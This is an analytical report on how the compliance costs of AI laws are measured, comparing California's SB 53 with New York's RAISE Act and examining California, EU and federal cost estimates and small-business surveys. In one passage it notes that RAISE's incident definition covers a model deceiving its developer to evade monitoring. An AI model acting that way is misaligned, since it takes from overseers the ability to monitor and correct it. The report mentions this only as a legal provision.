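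These figures don't apply to AI laws, because they describe the average restriction in a code that covers everything from crop insurance to aircraft.

### How much state AI bills share

Restriction counts are especially poor at measuring the burden of a patchwork of state laws. If ten states enact the same restriction, it is counted ten times, though a company may need only one compliance program. Measuring overlap requires comparing the laws with one another.

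*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 1,804 bills, 1,564 from the states and the rest from Congress. It is a joint project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University. It covers January 2023 to mid-April 2025 and leaves out budget bills and those that mention AI only in passing. Roughly 30 percent of the bills focus on setting up task forces.

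The researchers split each bill into sentences and compared those of at least ten words with the sentences of three model bills, which are templates that outside groups offer to legislators. One reportedly came from Workday, which sells human resources software. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wrote another, and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group, wrote the third. The software scored the similarity of each pair of sentences by how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. A bill counted as highly similar to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences scored 80 percent or more.

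| Model bill | Highly similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or 1.4 percent, closely followed one of the three templates that Pham and colleagues checked for copying. The other bills may still have much in common, since the study did not measure how much the bills resemble each other. Its threshold also excluded a Connecticut bill that reporters had earlier linked to the Workday template.

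Even a full comparison of wording would be an unreliable guide to cost. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to describe how they "handle" certain risks, while SB 53 uses the word "approach", and the difference probably has no practical effect. Changing "15 days" to "72 hours" in a reporting rule alters about as little text, but a company may need a different process to meet the shorter deadline. A person has to read the laws duty by duty to find the differences that matter.

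### SB 53 and the RAISE Act, duty by duty

Gluck reads the two best-known frontier safety laws this way in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and impose their heaviest duties only on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Comparison |
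|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly, post changes within 30 days | Same | Identical |
| Transparency report | Publish by the time a model is released | Same | Identical |
| Incident with imminent danger of death or serious injury | Report within 24 hours | Same | Identical |
| Other critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | New York stricter |
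| Registration | None | File ownership and contact details, renew every two years, pay a share of the program's costs | New York only |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, notices to staff, anonymous reporting channel | None | California only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones | New York stricter |

None of these duties requires a developer to break the other law. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both deadlines, though it has to send the report to two agencies. The laws differ slightly in scope, since RAISE exempts academic research at universities and covers only models with some connection to New York. Any model offered nationwide will have that connection.

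For a large developer that already complies with SB 53, RAISE therefore adds the registration, the fee and a faster incident process. The faster process probably takes the most staff time. Engineers may not understand what happened within 72 hours, so the company needs people on call who can decide whether an event qualifies as a critical incident. Most kinds of critical incident involve actual harm and should be rare. But the definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases risk, and deciding whether that has happened may take considerable judgment.

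The higher penalty costs nothing to a company that complies, but a company might worry about breaking the law by accident and having to pay $3 million, which is 0.6 percent of the revenue at which a developer becomes "large."

The overlap between the New York and California statutes could shrink. New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules under RAISE, including requirements for extra reporting after an incident, while California's technology department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. A comparison of the statutes will go out of date if New York adds rules.

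### Convergence beyond two states

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, compares nine sets of rules through June 2026: six state bills, the code of practice under the EU AI Act, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by the AI company Anthropic. All nine call on developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce risks. Nearly all also call for security measures, such as protecting a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behavior).

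For frontier safety, the states' methods of regulation are mostly similar, contrary to the administration's complaint, quoted by Hayden, that fifty states are heading in different directions. CSIS attributes the similarity to the same companies, experts and advocacy groups taking part in each negotiation. State legislators also dropped the most demanding proposals, such as the shutdown capability requirement in California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

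CSIS found much less agreement about which models and risks the rules should cover. The EU's strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above the American threshold and around fifteen between the two. The true numbers are probably higher, because many developers don't disclose how much computing they used. The EU code also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, which the state bills leave out. A developer that sells in Europe has to assess more models for more kinds of harm, so a shared format for safety frameworks saves it only part of the work.

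Incident reporting deadlines vary too. The EU code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for several other harms. A company can handle these differences by sorting incidents by type and meeting the shortest deadline for each. Differences in the rules on outside evaluation are harder to handle with a common process. SB 53 and RAISE require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, so a company that complies with both may still lack the outside evaluation that Illinois's SB 315 requires.

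CSIS also observes that the laws that passed tend to mirror what industry already does, which would make their added cost small. This is truer of some developers than others. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, which CSIS cites, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. If a law leads one of the other four to start such testing, its full cost counts as burden, but comparing the law with an industry-wide norm would miss that cost.

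These findings cover only a small group of safety laws, so they are not evidence that state rules on chatbots, insurance or hiring overlap to the same degree.

### Regulation in companies' own words

Other measures use what companies say about regulation. American public companies must describe their main risks in their annual reports. Steven Davis used these risk sections in *Regulatory Complexity and Policy Uncertainty* (2017) to measure companies' exposure to regulatory risk. In *Measuring the Cost of Regulation* (2020), Calomiris, Mamaysky and Yang used earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors and analysts. They found that companies with higher scores for regulation had slower sales growth afterwards, and the effect was weaker for large companies.

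Both approaches have an advantage over RegData because a company can mention any rule that worries it, including a state statute or a bill that has not passed. They could therefore capture some of the uncertainty that a list of enacted laws misses. But they measure expected burden, and a warning that AI laws "could increase our costs" doesn't show whether the company expects to spend $10,000 or $100 million.

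Companies also have reasons to exaggerate. Lawyers write risk sections partly to protect the company from shareholder suits, so listing a remote risk is safer than leaving it out. Executives on an earnings call may prefer to blame regulation for a bad quarter. An analyst's question about a law in the news can raise the score even if the law doesn't apply to the company.

Gaps in company reporting are a particular problem for measuring the burden of AI rules. Privately held developers and most start-ups don't file annual reports or hold public earnings calls, and start-ups are the companies that supporters of preemption worry about most. Large technology companies' reports and calls also cover antitrust, privacy and tax, which leaves less room for AI rules.

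Colorado's switch to a lighter AI law in May 2026 would be a good test of these measures, much as the 2005 energy act was for RegData. If risk sections track expected burden, companies that named the Colorado law as a risk in their 2025 reports should say less about it in their next ones. If the warnings remain, they are probably boilerplate.

### Finding the duties that could cause delay

Legal text is most useful for judging whether rules slow AI development when it shows which duties a company must meet before it can train or release a model. According to Gluck, SB 1047 would have required safety protocols and a shutdown capability before training began, and would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 and RAISE contain none of these provisions.

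Two of their duties do apply before release. Both laws require the transparency report by the day a model comes out, although a developer can include it in the system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model. RAISE also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model without a current registration. RegData's five search terms would miss that prohibition if the statute words it as Gluck does, "no large frontier developer may," because that wording doesn't contain the search term "may not." The registration filing consists mostly of names, addresses and owners, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, even though the prohibition sounds like the most drastic rule in either law.

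The transparency report is the more likely source of delay because it must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither law specifies which tests those assessments must include, so a reader can't tell from the statutes alone whether the work delays a release by an afternoon or a month.

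## Official cost estimates made before a rule takes effect

A statute can tell a developer which assessments to write, but not how many hours the writing will take. Governments estimate those hours before a rule takes effect, usually with the standard cost model, a method that Dutch officials developed for measuring paperwork. For a single obligation the estimate is

C = h × w × n × q

where h is the hours one task takes, w is the hourly wage, n is the number of companies and q is how often each performs the task in a year. If 1,000 companies must each file four reports a year, and a report takes 10 hours at $50 an hour, the rule costs $2 million a year. Because the inputs multiply, a mistake in any of them passes straight through to the total. If only 500 companies turn out to be covered, the cost is $1 million.

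The result is an incremental cost only if h leaves out work that companies would do anyway. The model has no term for delay or for products that companies change or drop.

### California's hours and wages

California has published the most detailed American cost estimate for rules on automated decisions. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, examined draft rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency. The package had five parts: updates to existing privacy rules, a clarification of when insurance companies must follow the state's privacy law, yearly cybersecurity audits, risk assessments for certain uses of personal information, and duties for businesses that use automated decision-making technology.

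Industry sources suggested that a risk assessment would take 120 hours. The estimate uses an hourly wage of $56.40, the average of the wages for office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61). The resulting cost is $6,768 per business in the first year.

Behnke and colleagues acknowledge that a complete risk assessment typically takes several employees months. They left most of that work out of their estimate because, in their reading, existing law already requires businesses to weigh the benefits of using personal information against the harm to consumers. They counted only the time needed to organize and record the results. This is the right way to calculate an incremental cost, but it assumes that every business already obeys the existing law. A company that had never weighed these benefits and harms would spend far more than the estimated 120 hours. The estimate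 also covers only one assessment per business, although some will need several.

The draft would also have barred a business from using personal information when the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. This ban could force companies to give up products, but the economists set the lost revenue at zero, reasoning that laws against unfair trade practices already prohibit such uses.

The hours for automated decisions are based on weaker evidence. Behnke and colleagues assumed that a software developer would spend four to six hours a day on compliance over 60 working days, or 240 to 360 hours. At $91.14 an hour, that is $21,874 to $32,810 per business. The hours came from their own understanding of the rules and from what industry experts told them about the other parts of the package. They also expected some businesses to need less work because they would already be complying with the original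 Colorado AI Act, but that act never applied.

### The share of businesses covered

Nobody knew how many of the 52,326 California businesses under the state's privacy law used automated technology in ways the draft rules would regulate, so the economists calculated the cost for 25, 50 and 100 percent of them and averaged the three results. They did the same for risk assessments.

| Share of businesses covered | Businesses | Risk assessments, first year | Automated decisions, first year (at 300 hours) |
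|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,082 | $89 million | $358 million |
| 50% | 26,163 | $177 million | $715 million |
| 100% | 52,326 | $354 million | $1,431 million |
| Average used in the assessment | about 30,500 | $207 million | $835 million |

Averaging the three scenarios amounts to assuming that 58 percent of businesses are covered, a share the assessment has no evidence for. The estimated cost quadruples from the lowest scenario to the highest, while raising the number of hours from 240 to 360 increases it by only half.

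The figure of 52,326 businesses is also uncertain. About 24,700 of them qualify because their revenue exceeds roughly $28 million. Nearly all the others are smaller companies in industries that handle a lot of personal information, and the economists assumed that all of them bought, sold or shared the data of at least 100,000 people or households. If no company with fewer than five employees meets that threshold, the group of smaller companies shrinks from 26,974 to 5,541.

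On the other hand, the assessment excludes companies with no physical presence in California, which lowers its total. The state requires an estimate only for California enterprises, so an Ohio company that sells to Californians may have to follow the rules without its costs being counted. Such companies are central to the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, so an official state estimate gives little information about the costs that matter most in the national debate.

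The California Department of Finance (2024), which reviews such assessments, generally agreed with the method. The estimated first-year cost of the whole package was $3.5 billion, including $2.0 billion for cybersecurity audits.

The economists then put the $3.5 billion into a model of the state's economy in which companies invest less when profits fall. In the model, investment fell by $31 billion in the first year, output by $50 billion and employment by 98,000 jobs. These results depend on both the cost estimate and how strongly investment responds to it. Investment fell by almost $9 for every dollar of compliance cost, a strong response that nobody has observed for rules of this kind.

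### How the estimate fell by half

The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its rules after public comment. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* lowered the estimated ten-year cost from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion.

| Part of the final rules | Cost over ten years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $3,438 million | 71% |
| Risk assessments | $621 million | 13% |
| Automated decisions | $448 million | 9% |
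| Updates to existing rules | $328 million | 7% |

The duties on automated decisions now apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision. The agency estimated that 10 percent of businesses, or 5,233, would have to comply, down from 58 percent. With the original hours and wage, that change lowers the first-year cost from $835 million to about $143 million. The agency got the 58 percent by averaging scenarios and based the 10 percent on its own "knowledge and expertise," so there is no way to tell how much of the saving comes from the much narrower rule and how much from a better guess about the same businesses.

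Part of the estimated saving on cybersecurity audits came from a change in the baseline. Because the law already requires reasonable security, the agency decided that every business should already be using a recognized security framework, and it cut its estimate of audit hours by 30 percent for all of them. The 2024 assessment had applied that cut to only 10 percent of covered businesses with revenue under $100 million. The change doesn't reduce the work for a company without such a framework, but the official estimate no longer includes all of that work.

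The final rules also dropped the notice and opt-out duties for businesses that use personal information to train automated decision-making technology. Of the draft's automated-decision rules, these duties applied most directly to AI development. The remaining $448 million in estimated costs falls mainly on deployers.

The agency's forecast of benefits is much harder to believe than its forecast of costs. The agency expects $282 billion in benefits over ten years, all from avoided cybercrime, with $111 billion in the tenth year alone. Victims in California reported about $2.2 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2023, according to Behnke and colleagues. Many victims never report, but the agency would need much stronger evidence than it offers to support a saving in one year of fifty times the reported losses. The agency did not try to quantify the benefits of the duties on automated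 decisions, so the $282 billion includes none of them.

### Where "nearly $16,000" comes from

Opponents of state AI laws often turn the California estimate into a cost per small business. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, said the rules would cost small businesses in California nearly $16,000 a year. They called the effect on companies elsewhere an "interstate innovation tax" and gave the example of a coffee shop owner who hesitates to use AI to expand across state lines.

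The number almost certainly comes from the California Privacy Protection Agency's final statement, which puts a small business's ongoing cost at $15,831 a year, down from $19,317 under the draft. The agency raised that estimate slightly, to $16,377, in its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, a form completed in August and September 2025.

Most small businesses in California will not have to pay this cost. The form lists between 6,915 and 27,659 affected small businesses statewide. A business is covered only if its revenue exceeds about $28 million, it buys, sells or shares the data of 100,000 people or households, or it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

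Even among covered small businesses, few are likely to face the full amount. The 2024 assessment estimated yearly costs after the first year at no more than 30 percent of first-year costs. For risk assessments and automated decisions together, that is less than $12,000, so the $15,831 must also include the yearly cybersecurity audit. A business below the revenue threshold needs that audit only if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The state used its registry of data brokers, which lists 500 companies, to identify such businesses. The "nearly $16,000" is therefore a reasonable estimate for a small data broker that also uses automated technology to make significant decisions, but it is misleading for a shop or a restaurant.

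Crenshaw and Richards also say that California's rule on algorithms will cost businesses over half a billion dollars, but they don't say over what period. The agency's estimate is $448 million over ten years.

One set of national job-loss estimates for a law like Colorado's original AI act varies widely with the economic model's starting assumption. If the law slowed small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17 percent, the country could lose 92,000 jobs. If it lowered productivity by 1 percent, as the Common Sense Institute, a research group, had projected for Colorado, the loss could reach 713,000 jobs. Neither assumption is based on observing the law in operation.

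### Rinehart's critique and the simulated compliance officers

Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, argued for AEI that California's 2024 assessment was too low, partly because it assumed that businesses would do the work themselves, when many small ones will have to hire outsiders. At $148 an hour, the rate Rinehart found for cybersecurity consultants, 120 hours cost $17,760 instead of $6,768. The objection is fair, and the state's wage figures also understate the cost of in-house work because they leave out benefits and payroll taxes.

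Rinehart's objection to averaging the three scenarios is less convincing. Rinehart preferred to assume that all 52,326 businesses would comply, on the grounds that the rule was meant for every business. But the duties on automated decisions applied only to businesses that used the technology in particular ways, which the agency later estimated at 10 percent of the total.

Rinehart then converted the costs into present values over ten years, using a discount rate of 2 percent. A present value reduces future costs because money due later is worth less today. With a first-year cost C₁ and a yearly cost afterwards equal to a share s of it,

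PV = C₁ + Σₜ sC₁ / 1.02ᵗ, for t = 1 to 9

The first-year cost of risk assessments, C₁, is $207 million. The state expected s to start at 30 percent and fall to 15 percent. If s stayed at 15 percent throughout, the next nine years would add $253 million, for a ten-year total of about $460 million. If it stayed at 30 percent, the total would be about $710 million. The published figures are roughly ten times higher.

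| Assumption | Duty | Rinehart's ten-year figure | Recomputed from the same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| State's average coverage | Risk assessments | $4.4–7.0 billion | $0.46–0.71 billion |
| State's average coverage | Automated decisions | $18–28 billion | $1.9–2.9 billion |
| All 52,326 businesses | Risk assessments | $7.6–12.0 billion | $0.79–1.2 billion |
| All 52,326 businesses | Automated decisions | $31–49 billion | $3.2–4.9 billion |

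The same conclusion holds without discounting. If all 52,326 businesses paid the full first-year cost of a risk assessment every year for ten years, the total would be $3.5 billion, still below the lowest published figure of $4.4 billion. The inputs Rinehart describes do not explain the gap. Dividing the published totals by about ten would correct them.

In the same article, Rinehart tried a new way of estimating hours, asking three language models (ChatGPT, Claude and Grok) to act as a compliance officer at a regulated company and say how long complying with each rule would take.

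| Hours per company | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Risk assessment, later years | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting rule, first year | 333 | 280 | Claude 1,140, Grok 380 |

Rinehart concluded that the models consistently predicted higher costs than the official sources, which suggested systematic underestimation. That is too strong for first-year hours, because ChatGPT's range for automated decisions lies mostly below the state's and its figure for the federal rule is lower than the official one. The criticism is better supported for later years under the California rules. All three models predicted higher costs for those years than the state, which had simply assumed that they would cost 15 to 30 percent of the first.

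Language models can list tasks that an economist forgot, and Grok's answer went through specific sections of the proposed rules. But no company had yet complied, so the models' estimates could not be checked against actual hours. The estimates may also include work that existing law already requires, which the state's figure of 120 hours leaves out. A compliance officer asked how long a risk assessment takes would probably include that work, and this difference alone could explain a figure of 400 hours or more. A better test would ask the models to estimate the costs of an older rule from its text alone, then compare their estimates with the costs companies have since recorded.

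Official estimates for bills, as opposed to regulations, often cover only the government's own costs. For AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, agencies' combined costs could reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to the state fiscal analysis quoted in AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*. The State Controller's Office alone expected to spend about $3.6 million from 2025 to 2028, including the cost of five to seven information security staff at the start. Public agencies would bear these costs as deployers, so the estimates give some indication of what a large private deployer might spend. They may be high, however, because an agency that expects extra work has a reason to ask for a generous budget.

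### Europe's 17 percent and €400,000

The two numbers that dominate arguments about the cost of the EU's AI Act come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues wrote for the European Commission in 2021. They applied the standard cost model to the duties then planned for high-risk AI systems.

| Requirement | Cost per AI system |
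|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The study assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop, so its estimate of €29,277 is 17 percent of the development cost. That percentage applies to a high-risk system whose developer does none of the required work already. The Commission's impact assessment gave a much lower estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that the system complies. The total is between 5 and 9 percent of the development cost.

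The €400,000 comes from a separate item, the quality management system that suppliers of high-risk systems need. This is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. The study estimated that creating one from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, with upkeep of about €71,000 a year. The highest set-up cost plus one year's upkeep is roughly €400,000. A company pays the set-up cost once and can use the procedures for all its high-risk systems.

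Mueller (2021) popularized the number in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Mueller wrote that a small business deploying a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000, enough to cut the profits of a company with €10 million in turnover by 40 percent. But the duty to have a quality management system falls on the supplier of a high-risk system, not on a business that only deploys one. Mueller also estimated the Act's total cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted that it would reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent.

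Three of the study's researchers replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (Laurer, Renda and Yeung, 2021) that the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15 percent of all AI systems, and only to companies that met none of the requirements beforehand. If high-risk systems account for a tenth of spending on AI, an extra 17 percent on them raises total spending by 1.7 percent. In that case, saying that the Act adds 17 percent to the cost of AI in Europe overstates the study's result about tenfold. The figure also doesn't cover general-purpose models, for which the Future Society, a nonprofit, made a separate estimate.

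In November 2025 the Commission forecast that its digital omnibus, the package that included the delay to the high-risk rules, would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The package also changed rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity, so the €5 billion is not a measure of what the AI Act would have cost. The high-risk duties had not started, so the estimated savings from delaying them are the difference between two forecasts.

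### A reporting rule for at most 15 companies

The California and EU estimates mostly concern businesses that use AI or build ordinary products with it. The Commerce Department made one of the few official estimates for frontier developers, for a rule its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024 under an executive order by President Biden. The rule would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to the government every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule.

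The bureau expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total and put the number of respondents at "between zero and 15 companies," according to Rinehart. The comparison with the language models uses 333 hours per company, which is the total divided by 15 and therefore the lowest possible average. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours, close to Claude's estimate of 1,140.

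The US Chamber of Commerce, the technology trade group TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. They may have been right, since engineers, security staff and lawyers would all handle a quarterly report on a company's most valuable models before the company filed it. Peko Wan, the chief executive of Pundi X, a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, estimated the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

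The dispute is not very important, because both estimates are small for companies that train the largest models. At an assumed $100 an hour, the bureau's estimate is $500,000 a year for the whole industry. At the top of Wan's range, 15 companies would pay $12.2 million in total, about 24 times as much. A duty to wait for approval could slow these companies down, but the proposal would have required only notification. An estimate in hours of paperwork would not have included that delay even if the rule had imposed it.

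### How accurate such forecasts are

The 5,000-hour figure is one of many estimates made under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires federal agencies to estimate the time that the public will spend on each form or survey. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 of these estimates in 2018. As Rinehart reports, 76 of them didn't convert the hours into dollars. One underestimated the burden by as much as $270 million, and another overestimated the time by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on the judgment of individual analysts, and their internal reviews missed large errors.

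Researchers nevertheless use these estimates because nothing else covers so many federal rules in a common unit. *Regulatory Intensity and Firm-Specific Exposure* (Kalmenovitz, 2023) uses the paperwork data to build an index of regulation and estimate how exposed individual companies were to it. An index based on hours distinguishes a two-minute form from a two-month report, unlike a count of words such as "shall." But it includes the errors that GAO found, and it leaves out state laws and any federal duty that involves no paperwork.

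GAO's examples show that errors occur in both directions but not which direction is more common. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compares forecasts for 28 rules, most of them on the environment or workplace safety, with what companies later spent. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 of the rules and too low for only 3.

Knowing why forecasters overestimated costs helps in judging AI rules. For the federal environmental and workplace rules, at least, estimates of cost per unit, such as the cost of controlling one ton of pollution, were too low about as often as they were too high. Forecasters were worse at predicting quantities, such as the number of tons. They misjudged what companies would have done without the rule, or assumed full compliance when some companies ignored it. In those cases the rule cost less than expected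 partly because it achieved less, so its benefits were probably overstated too. For some rules, particularly those that used economic incentives, companies also found cheaper ways to comply than forecasters had expected.

California's estimate is also weakest in its number of businesses. Its figure for hours per business is rough too, but less so, and revising the number of businesses explains most of the drop in the estimated cost of the automated-decision rules. If the older pattern holds, official totals for AI rules are more likely to be too high than too low. Rinehart inferred the opposite from the language models.

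There are reasons to doubt that it will hold. A pollution rule often requires equipment with a known price, and engineers can make it cheaper. An AI or privacy rule mostly requires the time of lawyers, managers and developers, and vague terms can increase that time without limit. The best-known American forecast for a rule of that kind was far too low. It was the Securities and Exchange Commission's estimate for the internal-control reports that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required.

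By April 1, 2028, businesses must tell the California Privacy Protection Agency how many risk assessments they conducted in 2026 and 2027, in total and for each type of activity. The filings will provide a count of covered businesses to compare with California's forecast and show whether it was reasonable to assume one assessment per business, but they won't include the hours spent on assessments.

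## Surveys of what companies say compliance costs them

The only way to learn how many hours companies spend on a rule is to ask them. Surveys can also record delays and dropped products, which official estimates leave out. Several organizations have surveyed companies about AI rules, but most did so before the main rules applied. The best-known sponsors also wanted lighter regulation.

### Past costs, forecasts and hypothetical laws

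Researchers can ask companies what they have spent on a rule, what they expect to spend, or what they would do if a certain law passed. Past spending is the easiest to check because companies have invoices and payroll records, although few track how much staff time goes to each legal requirement. The accuracy of a forecast depends on how well the company understands a rule it has not yet had to follow.

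Companies can misjudge even their own plans when the subject is new. In the third quarter of 2023, American businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to TechInformed's account of a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. By late 2025, when AI was more familiar, just over 20 percent expected to be using it six months later, and just over 21 percent were. Companies' forecasts of what an AI law will cost them before it has taken effect are probably more like the 2023 forecasts.

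Survey answers about hypothetical laws are the weakest evidence. Respondents usually haven't read the law or asked a lawyer whether it applies to them, and they lose nothing by answering wrongly. Business owners who oppose the law also have a reason to threaten to stop using AI, and nobody will check whether they do.

A randomized experiment can improve such questions. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than a thousand American managers to read about different proposed AI regulations, then asked them to make decisions about adopting AI, budgets and hiring. Reading about regulation generally made managers less likely to choose to adopt AI, though rules for a single industry had a smaller effect than general ones. Random assignment means that a general dislike of regulation can't explain the differences between groups, but the managers never had to carry out their decisions.

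### A survey of 557 small technology companies

The claim that regulation has delayed nearly 60 percent of European AI developers comes from *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) by ACT | The App Association, a trade group for small technology companies. The group's polling firm, TechnoMetrica, surveyed 557 owners and senior managers (434 in the EU and 123 in the UK) online between August 26 and September 7, 2025. Their companies had at most 250 employees and less than $35 million in revenue.

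| Question | Who answered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Has regulation delayed product development? | Developers | Significantly 14%, somewhat 45%, no 38%, unsure 4% |
| Have you removed or downgraded features to comply with EU rules? | Developers | Yes 35%, no 60%, unsure 6% |
| What yearly compliance burden do you expect? | All | Under $5,000 16%, $5,000–25,000 43%, $25,000–100,000 26%, more 5%, unsure 10% |
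| How will regulation affect adoption of AI? | All | Speed it up 61%, slow it 16%, no effect 14%, unsure 9% |
| How would additional regulation affect innovation? | All | Strengthen it 59%, no effect 21%, weaken it 15%, unsure 6% |

About half of the companies develop AI products, so the first two rows represent roughly 280 answers. Both questions are about past events, so the answers are better evidence than forecasts. But the results don't include the length of the delays. A developer who shipped two days late and one who shipped four months late could both have answered "somewhat."

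The figure for features also includes changes, such as adding a disclaimer, that cost something but that few people would call removing a feature. When developers described their changes, 63 percent named data handling, 61 percent named safety checks, and 33 percent said they had added or expanded disclaimers.

Most of the AI Act's duties hadn't started, so they can't have caused these delays directly. The bans had applied for seven months and the duties for new general-purpose models for less than five weeks. Some developers may have slowed down to prepare for the high-risk rules. Others blamed different laws, with 18 percent citing privacy and security rules and 2 percent citing tariffs and taxes. In its summary of the survey, ACT | The App Association also criticizes the EU's privacy law, its Digital Markets Act for large platforms, and two British laws. Postponing the AI Act would not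 remove delays that those laws cause.

In the trade group's parallel American survey, 44 percent of developers reported delays from regulation, although the United States has no general AI law. If companies in both places understood the question the same way, the difference of about 15 percentage points is a better first guess at the effect of Europe's stricter rules than the full 59 percent. It is still only a guess, because the two groups of companies may differ in other ways.

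Fifty-nine percent of companies in the survey expected to spend a modest amount, less than $25,000 a year. However, each answer choice paired a dollar range with a range of staff hours, and the two don't always match. For example, 300 hours of work at $60 an hour would cost $18,000, which falls in the $5,000–25,000 range, but 300 hours belongs in the next range up.

In its summary, the trade group calls European regulation "a brake" and omits the answers in the last two rows of the table, where most companies expected regulation to help. Respondents may want clear rules but resent waiting for guidance. Alternatively, people rushing through a ten-minute online questionnaire may tend to agree with whatever it suggests, which would make their answers about delays unreliable too.

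### The loss of $109,000 to $375,000

ACT also estimated that small technology companies in the EU and UK each lose an average of $109,000 to $375,000 a year. The trade group calculated these amounts from a few survey answers and several assumptions, and no company reported losing them. The calculation also contains an error.

The larger part of the loss consists of savings that companies missed because they got new AI models late. For a delay of m months, the formula is

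L = $1.75 million × (m / 12) × 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70

The $1.75 million is the median company's yearly operating expenses. Of the companies using AI, 85 percent said it saved them money, and 60 percent of all companies said they got AI tools later than companies elsewhere. The trade group assumed that half of the savings depended on the delayed models and that companies made up 30 percent of the loss in other ways. Under these assumptions, the estimated loss is $78,000 for a three-month delay and about $312,000 for a twelve-month delay.

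The formula leaves out the share of costs that AI saves, so it treats a company's entire operating expenses as savings from AI. The median saving was 8.9 percent of costs, and including it reduces the loss to about $7,000 for three months and $28,000 for twelve. The published figures are also implausible because the median AI user planned to spend only $20,235 on AI in 2025.

The rest of the published loss, $31,000 to $62,000, is lost revenue. This estimate assumes that 29 percent of all companies lost clients or revenue opportunities, but that appears to be the share only among companies with delayed access. Correcting for this as well lowers the total to between $26,000 and $65,000. The corrected total still assumes that an affected company loses 5 to 10 percent of its revenue, a share the survey did not measure.

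In its press release for the survey, *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, ACT | The App Association repeats the original figures and urges American lawmakers to "take note." Jones (2025) reported in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, for the news site Semafor, that the group's president also called for Europe to pause.

### What companies said they would do

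The best-known American figures come from hypothetical questions. Crenshaw and Richards report that 65 percent of small businesses were concerned about rising litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. One-third said they would scale down their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like those of Colorado and California, and another fifth said they would be less likely to use it at all. Their article for the US Chamber of Commerce gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions.

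Most small businesses fall outside California's rules, so many owners were answering about a duty they would never have. An owner who learned of the exemption would have no reason to cut back on AI. But some owners may never learn of it and avoid AI out of caution, which would be a real effect of the law. Researchers could measure this by asking owners what they think the law requires before asking what they would do.

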